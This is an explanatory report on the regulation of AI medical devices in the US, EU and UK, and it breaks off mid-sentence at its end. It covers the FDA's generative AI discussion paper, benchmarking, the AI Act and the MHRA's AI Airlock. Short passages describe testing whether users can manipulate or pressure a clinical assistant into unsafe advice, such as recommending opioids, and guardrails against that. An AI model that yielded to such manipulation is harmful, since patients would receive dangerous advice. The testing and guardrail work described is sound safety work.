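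UpDoc can now serve as a predicate. The maker of a later app that also takes readings by voice could cite UpDoc, and voice entry would then count as a similarity, even though the public record contains no clinical test of that feature. Reviewers could still ask the maker for more evidence.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or speech, and large language models are the best-known kind. The FDA may already have authorised a device that uses it, UpDoc, though some accounts still say it has authorised none. UpDoc would count if a language model runs the conversation while the fixed rules set the dose. The FDA's documents do not settle this, because they refer to a "Conversation Service" but never mention a language model or any other AI.

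The same omission could keep UpDoc out of counts based on the FDA's list of AI devices. The agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and checking each device's classification. UpDoc's summaries lack those terms, and the FDA classified it as a dose calculator. A researcher who relied on the list could wrongly conclude that no such device existed. The total of 1,614 is therefore best read as the number of devices the FDA has identified as using AI, and the true number is probably higher.

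A device can be built on a foundation model without being generative. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a foundation-model-based product that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. It gained 510(k) clearance in September 2026. Hospitals use it much like other detection software, and testers can score it against a reference standard in the same way.

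The FDA announced in 2025 that it would look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, including language models, so that doctors and patients could recognise them. Tagging will depend partly on what makers disclose. The agency has encouraged them to include the relevant information in their applications, but UpDoc's public summary, written in December 2025, does not specify what kind of software talks to the patient. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices.

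## The FDA's proposal to examine generative AI like a clinician

The X-ray software either flags a film or doesn't, so testers can count its right answers. Suppose a company sells a chat assistant that asks adults about new symptoms and advises them how soon to see a doctor. Even if it asked only 20 yes-or-no questions, patients could give more than a million combinations of answers, and the number of possible inputs is far larger when they can type whatever they like.

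The assistant may also answer the same question differently each time. If it gives dangerous advice in one run out of 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The tester would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Scoring is harder because several different replies can all be good advice. A chat can also start with general facts about headaches and end with an instruction to stop taking a drug. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA says methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for such products.

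On 18 August 2026, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA suggested assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, whose exams don't cover every possible case. The paper includes 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

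Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's earlier work on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and the agency set policy through individual decisions until the main guidance followed years later. It has made few such decisions on generative AI so far. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, although some in the industry count UpDoc's insulin app as one.

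### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without directing anyone, as a heart-risk score does. The next levels are information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The table places three of the FDA's examples on this grid, taken from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

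| Function | How independently it acts | If the output is wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs an action that the patient takes | Limited: the rash lasts longer | Low |
| Advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Directs an action that the patient takes | Severe: a heart attack goes untreated | High |
| Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself | Acts without a clinician's approval | Severe: the drug can cause fatal bleeding | Highest |

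The FDA ranks software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat below the stroke example, so autonomy alone does not put a function in the top corner.

The same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The FDA is also considering the harm from sending too many people for care. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists these harms as unnecessary treatment, strain on resources, anxiety and lost trust. If 20 of every 1,000 users with chest discomfort are having a heart attack, an assistant that sends everyone to hospital catches all 20 but also sends 980 people who did not need to go.

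*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The match is loose because the grid's independence axis affects whether anyone catches an error in time, but no axis covers how often the software makes errors. A supervised tool that is wrong one time in ten could hurt more patients than an autonomous one that is wrong one time in 10,000. This omission is acceptable if the grid only determines how much evidence a maker must supply, since that evidence should establish the error rate.

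The FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington adds that the grid does not settle whether a function is a medical device, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that makers may design products to avoid a stricter category if a small difference in wording brings much heavier requirements. A maker could, for example, change "go to hospital" to "people with these symptoms often go to hospital". The FDA says it would look at the substance, but the Chamber reasonably asks for clear criteria and worked examples.

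### Ten things to benchmark

Assessment before sale would begin with benchmarking, running the device on defined, reusable sets of test cases without using it in anyone's care. The FDA lists ten elements. The tests below are invented examples for the symptom assistant.

| Element | What a tester might check |
|---|---|
| Safety: recognising danger | How soon the assistant tells a user to call an ambulance when a headache is followed by slurred speech |
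| Safety: staying within scope | Whether users can trick or pressure it into recommending opioids, and whether it refuses reasonable questions |
| Safety: handling uncertainty | Whether it admits doubt when the evidence is contested or out of date |
| Proficiency: clinical knowledge | Whether it knows which common drugs are unsafe in pregnancy |
| Proficiency: gathering information | Whether it asks about recent travel before settling on flu |
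| Proficiency: working with numbers | Whether it converts pounds to kilograms correctly and queries a temperature of 61°C |
| Proficiency: communication | Whether people with limited reading skills understand the advice |
| Generalisability: robustness | Whether the advice stays the same when the tester repeats or rewords the question |
| Generalisability: subgroups | Whether it works equally well across ages, dialects and levels of literacy |
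| Conduct as an agent, for software that takes actions | Whether it notices a failed booking, and asks before cancelling an appointment |

A maker would use the elements that fit the product's intended use and risk. Reviewers would need to see each element's score separately, because a device that scored 98% on nine elements and 50% on recognising danger would still average 93%.

The FDA recognises that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The questions may have leaked into a model's training data, the cases may not resemble real patients, and a test stops being useful once every model scores near the top. As one remedy, outside organisations could keep secret test sets. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether such organisations could carry out part of the assessment.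 Using the same secret test for every product would let reviewers compare them, but outsiders could not check the quality of the questions.

The examination also needs a pass mark. Lenz objects that the FDA does not explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary, and argues that the agency should have addressed this before discussing risk or test methods.

### Who marks the answers

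Under the FDA's principles, makers should fix their methods and pass marks in advance, and should base their marking schemes on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. The adjudicators who do the marking should be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model, and so should any language model used as an adjudicator.

Makers want to use language models to mark outputs because doctors' time is expensive. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of testing, suggests marking 1,000 reports by hand and using them to train a model to mark the rest. It proposes that engineers and radiologists audit the model's marking, with an acceptance rate above 95%.

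An audit has to measure how many dangerous replies the marker catches, because its overall rate of agreement with doctors can be high even if it catches none. Suppose the symptom assistant gives 10,000 replies, of which 100 are dangerous, and the marker passes all 10,000. It agrees with the doctors on 9,900 replies, or 99%, but misses every dangerous one. Two models from different companies may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar text, in which case independent ownership gives less protection than it seems to.

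### From test cases to patients

Benchmarks can't fully show how a device works in real use, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. A retrospective evaluation uses stored information from real patients. This suits software that drafts reports better than it suits a chat assistant, because an old transcript contains answers to somebody else's questions.
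2. A shadow deployment runs the device alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff. The symptom assistant could follow a nurse's phone calls in this way, though it still could not choose the questions.
3. Standardised patients are trained actors who play patients, as they do in medical schools. They can test a whole conversation, but they may describe their symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.
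4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which output came from the device.
5. A prospective study may assign new patients at random to use the device or not.

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case, but some test with real users seems essential for a tool that talks to patients. In a randomised study that Bean and colleagues at Oxford posted in 2025, language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of written cases. Members of the public who used the same models on the same cases did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used other sources. A medical exam would not have revealed this problem, though the models dated from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

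Lenz points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and finds the methods reasonable. Deciding how many patients to include is harder, and the FDA is asking for advice on it. By the rule of three, even 300 sessions with actors without a dangerous reply would be consistent with a rate of nearly 10,000 dangerous sessions in a million.

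The result also depends on what the device is compared with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or a "median clinician in practice". A device that matches the median clinician does worse than about half of all clinicians. It could still help someone who would otherwise see no clinician, and the FDA asks whether to compare devices with the care patients would get without them. But the device would also be available to people who could have seen a good doctor.

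### The product and the model underneath

The FDA would assess the finished product as users will encounter it. Many makers will build on another company's foundation model, but that model's exam results are limited evidence of how the product will behave. The product's behaviour also depends on the maker's instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves, its filters and its user interface. For example, an app that cuts off long replies could remove a warning the model put in the last line.

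Device makers may know little about a model they did not build. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer will announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA uses a similar arrangement for drugs, where a gel capsule manufacturer may not want to reveal the capsule's ingredients to the drug company.

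A master file would not authorise the model for any use, and a device maker would still have to prove that its device works. The FDA concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Hospitals and outside researchers would gain little directly, because they could not read the file.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

No test before sale can cover every situation that an open-ended device will encounter. The FDA is therefore considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The monitoring could include repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations.

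Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before launch measures one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change and can find failures nobody predicted. It adds that large studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its first argument is sound. The Epic sepsis model's results, for example, varied across hospitals. The American Hospital Association made a similar case in comments on an earlier FDA consultation, reported by 24x7, where it suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance.

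The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the uncertainty. Suppose the symptom assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. Reviewers who read conversations at random need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case. If they read 500 a month, that takes six months, and 600 people receive dangerous advice in that time. Concentrating on conversations about chest pain would probably find the fault sooner, but the reviewers might still not know what happened to the patients.

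The proposal also depends on the monitoring being done. The Paragon Health Institute warns that few will do it if it costs too much or burdens staff. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be. When the FDA consulted on monitoring earlier, industry groups opposed universal requirements after sale, according to Healthcare Dive. If the FDA relaxed its requirements before sale and then failed to require monitoring afterward, patients would be left with weaker premarket checks and without the monitoring meant to make up for them.

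Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data gathered after a product goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. An FDA pilot called TEMPO goes further than the discussion paper by exempting participating companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

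The trade is easiest to defend for functions like the poison ivy advice, where errors do little harm and the maker can correct them. With the stroke orders, the first error could kill a patient before monitoring detected it.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

The FDA took the comparison with doctors partly from academic work. Innolitics lists three papers that the agency cites, including one in which Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a licensing framework for clinical AI. *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) reports a similar proposal by a researcher, Bressman. He or she thinks the FDA's existing approach worked reasonably well for AI that read images or heart traces, because each product had a specific use. Language models have a much wider range of uses, so Bressman would license them as states license doctors, with training before release and supervision in use.

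Under such a scheme, the symptom assistant might first pass an exam, then advise patients only with a nurse checking each reply, and gain more independence if its record was good. Regulators would re-examine it from time to time and could suspend its licence.

The FDA proposes to assess generative AI like a clinician, but it would still authorise a device for a stated intended use, whereas a medical licence lets a doctor practise broadly. The difference matters legally because US states license doctors and federal law limits the FDA's power to interfere with medical practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

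Doctors themselves are wary. A resolution quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI* (2026) calls on the American Medical Association (AMA) to study the licensing of AI that performs clinical functions. Avani Patel, a doctor from Mississippi, said in the debate that medicine must remain under physicians' oversight and that AI should not replace them. Doctors have relevant expertise, but their jobs are also at stake.

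### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, objects to general "competency" as a concept. It wants makers to show how well a device performs particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to state where it is unreliable. In practice this may not differ much from the FDA's plan, which would also fit the tests to the intended use. But patients might trust an assistant labelled "competent" with questions that nobody had tested it on.

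The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier simply because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, although patients are less likely than doctors to notice a mistake in either tool.

Outside the consultation, the AMA has asked Congress for limits on mental health chatbots. According to Medical Economics, the AMA argues that rules written for static products cannot deal with a chatbot that moves from casual conversation to something close to therapy in a single session. The FDA's interest in whole conversations partly addresses this concern, but only for products it regulates. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, including those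 not marketed for health.

Patients may also not know that they are dealing with AI. MedTech Dive reported that a patient speaker named Cordovano, at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know when AI was used in their care. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, the neuroscientist David Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the discussion paper never mentions neurodivergent users. The omission could matter for the symptom assistant, since some autistic people describe pain in ways that a model may misread.

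### Does an exam predict practice?

Medical exam results predict something about how doctors practise. In 2007 Tamblyn and colleagues found that Canadian doctors with low communication scores in a national clinical skills exam later attracted more complaints to medical regulators. But examiners can assume that anyone able to pass can also remember what a patient said five minutes ago and see that a weight of 700 kilograms must be a typing error. A language model may answer a hard question about a rare disease and then make a mistake no doctor would make. The FDA's ten elements would reveal some of these gaps, but only those somebody thought to test for.

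A model's error can also reach more patients than a doctor's. If one doctor in 1,000 is wrong about a drug interaction, only that doctor's patients are at risk, but a model that makes the same error could repeat it to every user who takes the two drugs.

On the other hand, testers can examine a model far more thoroughly than they can examine a doctor. They can give it 10,000 cases, repeat each one 100 times, and test the exact version that patients will use. This is a good reason to make its exam much longer and more unusual than a doctor's.

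Exams are also only part of the reason patients can rely on doctors. Doctors must record their reasoning, and they can lose their licence or be sued. KevinMD's *Why accountability in medicine must guide health care AI* (2026) argues that AI should meet the same standard, and that no recommendation should stand unless someone can trace it to the patient's own account. Traceable records would help, but the threat of losing a licence or being sued can't deter software, so people or companies have to bear the duties. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to bear them, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is probably true of the model itself, but the hospital decides which patients will use it and whether a nurse checks the replies.

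## How the European Union and the United Kingdom check clinical models

In the United States, a government agency decides whether the X-ray software may go on sale. In the European Union, the maker takes it to a notified body, usually a private company that a member state has designated to assess devices. The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, and the AI Act will add duties from August 2028. Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law and plans to reform them.

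### The X-ray software under the Medical Device Regulation

The maker first determines the software's risk class, which affects how closely others will check it. Under Rule 11, the MDR's special rule for software, a product that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could lead to serious harm or an operation, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

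A missed collapsed lung can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the X-ray software in class III. EU guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on how much the software contributes to the decision. For a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, but software that helps staff decide whom to look at first is in class IIb. The maker would therefore argue for class IIb. Class III would normally require a new clinical study and a public summary of the evidence.

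Under the directive that preceded the MDR, makers put a lot of software in class I, which needs no outside assessment. Some of those products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers do not change them significantly. A hospital that sees a CE mark on older software should therefore ask whether anyone other than the maker has assessed it.

The maker then compiles a technical file that must show how the software meets each applicable safety and performance requirement in the MDR. These requirements are general and set no minimum sensitivity. Much of the file, such as the intended use, design, risk file and test results, would also appear in an FDA application.

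The file includes a clinical evaluation, which for software covers the same three points as the guidance that the FDA withdrew in January 2026. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, textbooks establish the link between the output and the condition, and a test on stored films might cover much of the rest. The maker can use clinical data from an equivalent device only if it has enough access to the other maker's data, and a competitor has little reason to give that access.

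The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the technical file. It reviews the file for every class III device, but for class IIb it needs to review only a sample, with at least one device from each group of similar products. A firm with several class IIb triage tools could therefore sell one whose file no outside reviewer had yet read. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker then signs a declaration that the software meets the law and adds the CE mark.

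The notified body returns at least once a year, and since the PIP breast implant scandal it must also make unannounced visits. The maker must report serious incidents to national authorities and, for class IIb devices, update a safety report every year.

### How this differs from US review

| | US 510(k) clearance | EU certificate, class IIb |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA | A notified body issues the certificate, and the maker declares conformity |
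| Who pays | The maker, through a fee set under federal law | The maker, which also chooses the notified body |
| What reviewers compare the software with | An earlier device, plus any special controls | The MDR's requirements, in light of current medical practice |
| What the public can read | The clearance letter and usually a summary of the evidence | Database entries for the device and its certificate |

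The EU's comparison is better in principle. A notified body is supposed to assess whether the software's benefits outweigh its risks, given the alternatives available to patients. Comparison with a weak predecessor therefore should not help the software pass, as it can in a chain of 510(k) clearances.

Outsiders can't easily check whether notified bodies apply that test well. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. If the maker wins its argument for class IIb, a hospital will have to ask it for the evidence. Some makers publish studies voluntarily. In 2021 van Leeuwen and colleagues found peer-reviewed evidence for only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. A later count of 173 products found such evidence for about two-thirds.

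### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product laws listed in the Act and needs outside assessment under that law. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, because most need assessment by a notified body. The X-ray software would be high-risk in either class IIb or class III.

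| Duty in the AI Act | For the X-ray software | What the MDR already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | The maker checks its training and test films for gaps and bias, and makes sure they represent the patients and settings where hospitals will use the software | Clinical evidence for the intended patients, with no specific rule on training data |
| Logging | The software automatically records events that would help someone trace a fault | No general duty |
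| Human oversight | Radiologists can understand the software's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it | Design and instructions that reduce errors by users |
| Accuracy and robustness | The instructions state how accurate the software is, and the maker protects it against faults and manipulated inputs | Reliable performance and protection against unauthorised access |

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The maker would have to state its claimed sensitivity in the instructions. This would make the claim easier to check, but it would not make 90% a legal minimum.

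Hospitals must also assign oversight to trained staff, monitor how the software works and normally keep its logs for at least six months. The MDR mostly regulates manufacturers and contains much less about how hospitals use a device.

The Act makes its requirements part of the MDR assessment, so one notified body can check both, using one technical file. As passed in 2024, the Act also takes the body's role well beyond auditing the maker's procedures. The body can see the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the maker's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model.

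The combined assessment needs notified bodies whose staff understand both medicine and machine learning. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* (2025) reports slow progress in designating notified bodies for the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting a body apply once for designation under both laws. These bodies also have few agreed tests for accuracy because harmonised standards are missing.

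### The Digital Omnibus

The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules for products to start a year after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* (2026). On 7 May 2026 they agreed that the rules would start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, including medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

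The old starting date for device makers was 2 August 2027, so they gained a year. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, gives that date as 2 August 2026, which was the date for stand-alone systems.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the position corresponds to the final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force three days later.

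The main dispute over medical devices was how the Act should apply to them. The Act divides product laws into two lists. Makers of products covered by the first list, which includes medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft, the EU only has to take those requirements into account when it writes the rules for those products.

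The European Parliament wanted to move medical devices to the second list, but the governments' position prevailed. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not.

Device makers got some concessions. The Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already has an equivalent, but makers must meet both until it does. Pinsent Masons describes the deal as removing overlapping requirements for AI in regulated products, which overstates what device makers received. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to use may no longer count as high-risk, but this doesn't help the maker of the X-ray software, because that software is itself the device.

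A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise the MDR and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. In June 2026, MedTech Europe described the revision as still under way. Unless it passes, manufacturers have to plan for both laws.

### Do the two laws duplicate each other?

MedTech Europe argues that the MDR is already rigorous, and that the AI Act adds complexity without raising safety standards. Patients could wait longer for useful products as a result. The two laws do overlap, since both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale.

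The laws can also use different concepts for similar things. DLA Piper reports the association's concern about "substantial modification", the AI Act's term for a change that may require a new assessment. The MDR has its own tests for which changes matter. A maker that retrained the X-ray software might have to judge the change separately under each law, and could reach different conclusions.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further and argues that the high-risk duties themselves are excessive. She thinks the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time.

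The case for keeping both laws is that the MDR was written for devices in general. In joint guidance in 2025, the EU's device coordination group and its AI board said that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. For example, a clinical evaluation could miss that the X-ray model had learned to find chest drains if the test films came from the same hospitals as the training films. The duty to examine the training data gives the maker a reason to look for treated patients before the test.

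DLA Piper lists other questions that device law leaves open, such as how a maker can validate a product when another company hosts the language model inside it. The list does not show that the AI Act answers these questions, and DLA Piper expects the answers to come from further guidance or a revision of the MDR.

The industry's argument is strongest on risk management and documentation, and weakest on training data, logs and hospitals' duties. The EU could add the missing rules on these three subjects to the MDR, which would give makers a single law without losing the protection. Whether this would be good for device makers depends on how much of the AI Act the EU carried over.

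### The UK's AI Airlock

Great Britain's device rules are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced, while Northern Ireland follows current EU law. Private approved bodies, overseen by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), do much the same work in Great Britain as notified bodies do in the EU. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so the maker of the X-ray software could use its EU certificate there.

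The MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where these rules do not suit AI. In this regulatory sandbox, companies and the regulator work through problems with real products under supervision. The pilot covered four technologies, including a tool for monitoring AI in hospitals and software to help doctors plan cancer treatment (MHRA, 2025). Hospital Management reports that a key lesson from the pilot was the need to watch for changes in performance and for users who rely on a product too much.

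The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes seven products, chosen from 51 applications.

| Product | What it does | What the Airlock examined |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients | When note-taking turns into clinical advice |
| Nu & Aegis | Chats with and monitors people on a weight-loss programme | When a wellness product becomes a medical device |
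| Safe Summarisation | Summarises a patient's hospital stay at discharge | How to monitor and update it using an NHS data platform |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | How to monitor a product when few patients have the disease |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by the likelihood of cancer | How to detect worse performance on some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reviews tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy to use when laboratories differ |
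| Octopath | Reviews tissue slides for cancer | How to evaluate and update a range of algorithms |

Four of the seven took part only through simulation workshops: Nu & Aegis, Eye2Gene, DeepX AI and Octopath. The other three did all their own testing and analysis, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The regulator helped shape the questions and advised on methods. The results are therefore useful for finding problems but are not independent evidence that the products work.

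The most informative results came from TORTUS, whose developer tested two safeguards in a virtual environment and then alongside real consultations. The Shell, which removed invented content, worked well in both settings. The Context Guardrail was meant to stop users from manipulating the software into doing things outside its purpose. It worked in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the software.

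The software still produced content outside its purpose. About 39% of real notes contained out-of-scope content without active guardrails, and 20% did with them. The Context Guardrail performed poorly in real use, so some other safeguard probably accounts for most of that improvement.

A product's stated purpose decides whether the MHRA regulates it. Under recent MHRA guidance, described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, some voice tools used only to transcribe, summarise or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. A disclaimer in the brochure won't stop such a tool from suggesting diagnoses, and if it does suggest them, it may be acting as a medical device that nobody has assessed.

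TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so about 11 in every 1,000 outputs counted were wrong. Precision measures only what the software produces, so a note that omitted a penicillin allergy could still score perfectly. Some experts advising the Airlock wanted fewer than one error in 100, although clinicians admitted that their own transcription might be no better. A workshop proposal to combine the number of errors with their severity is sensible, since a wrong drug dose should count for more than a misspelt street name.

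High accuracy can weaken human review. Workshop participants expected doctors to read notes less carefully as they came to trust the software, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. For Safe Summarisation, participants considered tracking how long staff spend reviewing a summary and how much they edit it. A fall in review time from two minutes to five seconds would be a warning, although neither measure proves that someone read the summary properly.

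Each feature of the weight-loss product looked low-risk on its own, but the combination of test results, a long memory and personal advice made it seem like a medical device to the workshop participants. A regulator that reviewed each new feature separately could miss this.

The Airlock also found that a statistically significant change may not matter to patients. With records of 100,000 collapsed lungs, a fall in the X-ray software's sensitivity from 90% to 89.5% would be statistically significant but make little practical difference. At a hospital with only 30 cases in three months, a fall to 80% would matter a lot but could be within the margin of error.

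### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), and 73% of respondents doubted that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not represent the public.

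The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The MHRA should authorise new models in stages, starting with close supervision and tight limits, much as learner drivers in Britain display L-plates.
- Someone should monitor AI devices throughout their working life.
- The public should be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
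- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers.

HTN adds that the Commission wants fines for manufacturers that break the rules and closer attention to software that manufacturers themselves classify as class I. The Airlock's experts had noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a class I device before it enters the market. The Commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff do not carry all the responsibility.

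Staged authorisation resembles the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. The British version would at first limit use to suitable settings, such as hospitals that can show they are ready for AI. That should reduce the harm from an early mistake. But results from well-prepared hospitals may not hold elsewhere, so the MHRA would need evidence from ordinary hospitals before it removed the limits. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the staff and systems to monitor AI at scale.

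The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the MHRA was due to publish draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December and that a full plan should follow by spring 2027. The government has promised only to explore the options for staged authorisation. The third phase of the Airlock will test ways of monitoring devices after sale.

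### Working with the FDA

The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, and further principles on planned changes in 2023. The MHRA says the National Commission included two US experts. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, FDA and MHRA officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

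The MHRA also plans to rely more on FDA decisions. Healthcare Management's *UK and US regulators forge new collaboration on medical technologies and AI* says the necessary reforms were meant to become law in 2026, with new routes opening from 2027. Reliance would spare manufacturers from repeating tests and let the MHRA concentrate on products that no trusted regulator has examined.

Relying on US decisions could also carry over weaknesses in the US evidence. If the new routes cover 510(k) clearances for software like UpDoc, the insulin app, a product could reach British patients based on its similarity to an earlier American device. The MHRA would need to see the underlying tests, and would still need to know whether the results hold for NHS patients.

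## Updates and monitoring after a model is in use

The FDA clears the X-ray software, or a notified body certifies it, based on tests of one version on patients from one period. A hospital may then use the software for years, while the maker will want to improve the model and the hospital will buy new machines and see different patients.

### How performance changes when the code does not

Suppose the software catches 95% of large lung collapses and 70% of small ones, and four in five collapses are large. Its overall sensitivity is 90%. Then emergency doctors start using ultrasound at the bedside, which finds many of the large collapses before anyone takes an X-ray. If half the collapses that still reach the software are small, its sensitivity drops to about 83%, although nobody has changed the model.

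The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists other causes, such as revised clinical guidelines and changes in how staff use a device. Some changes are sudden. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, after the arrival of Covid-19 set off spurious warnings.

### Changes planned in advance

US makers generally need a new FDA application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model often counts as such a change. A maker might therefore put off fixing a model it knows is weak on portable films. A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem. The maker includes the plan in an application, and once the FDA authorises it, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. The first such plans date from 2020, according to Covington, and Congress explicitly authorised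 them in December 2022.

The FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 version:

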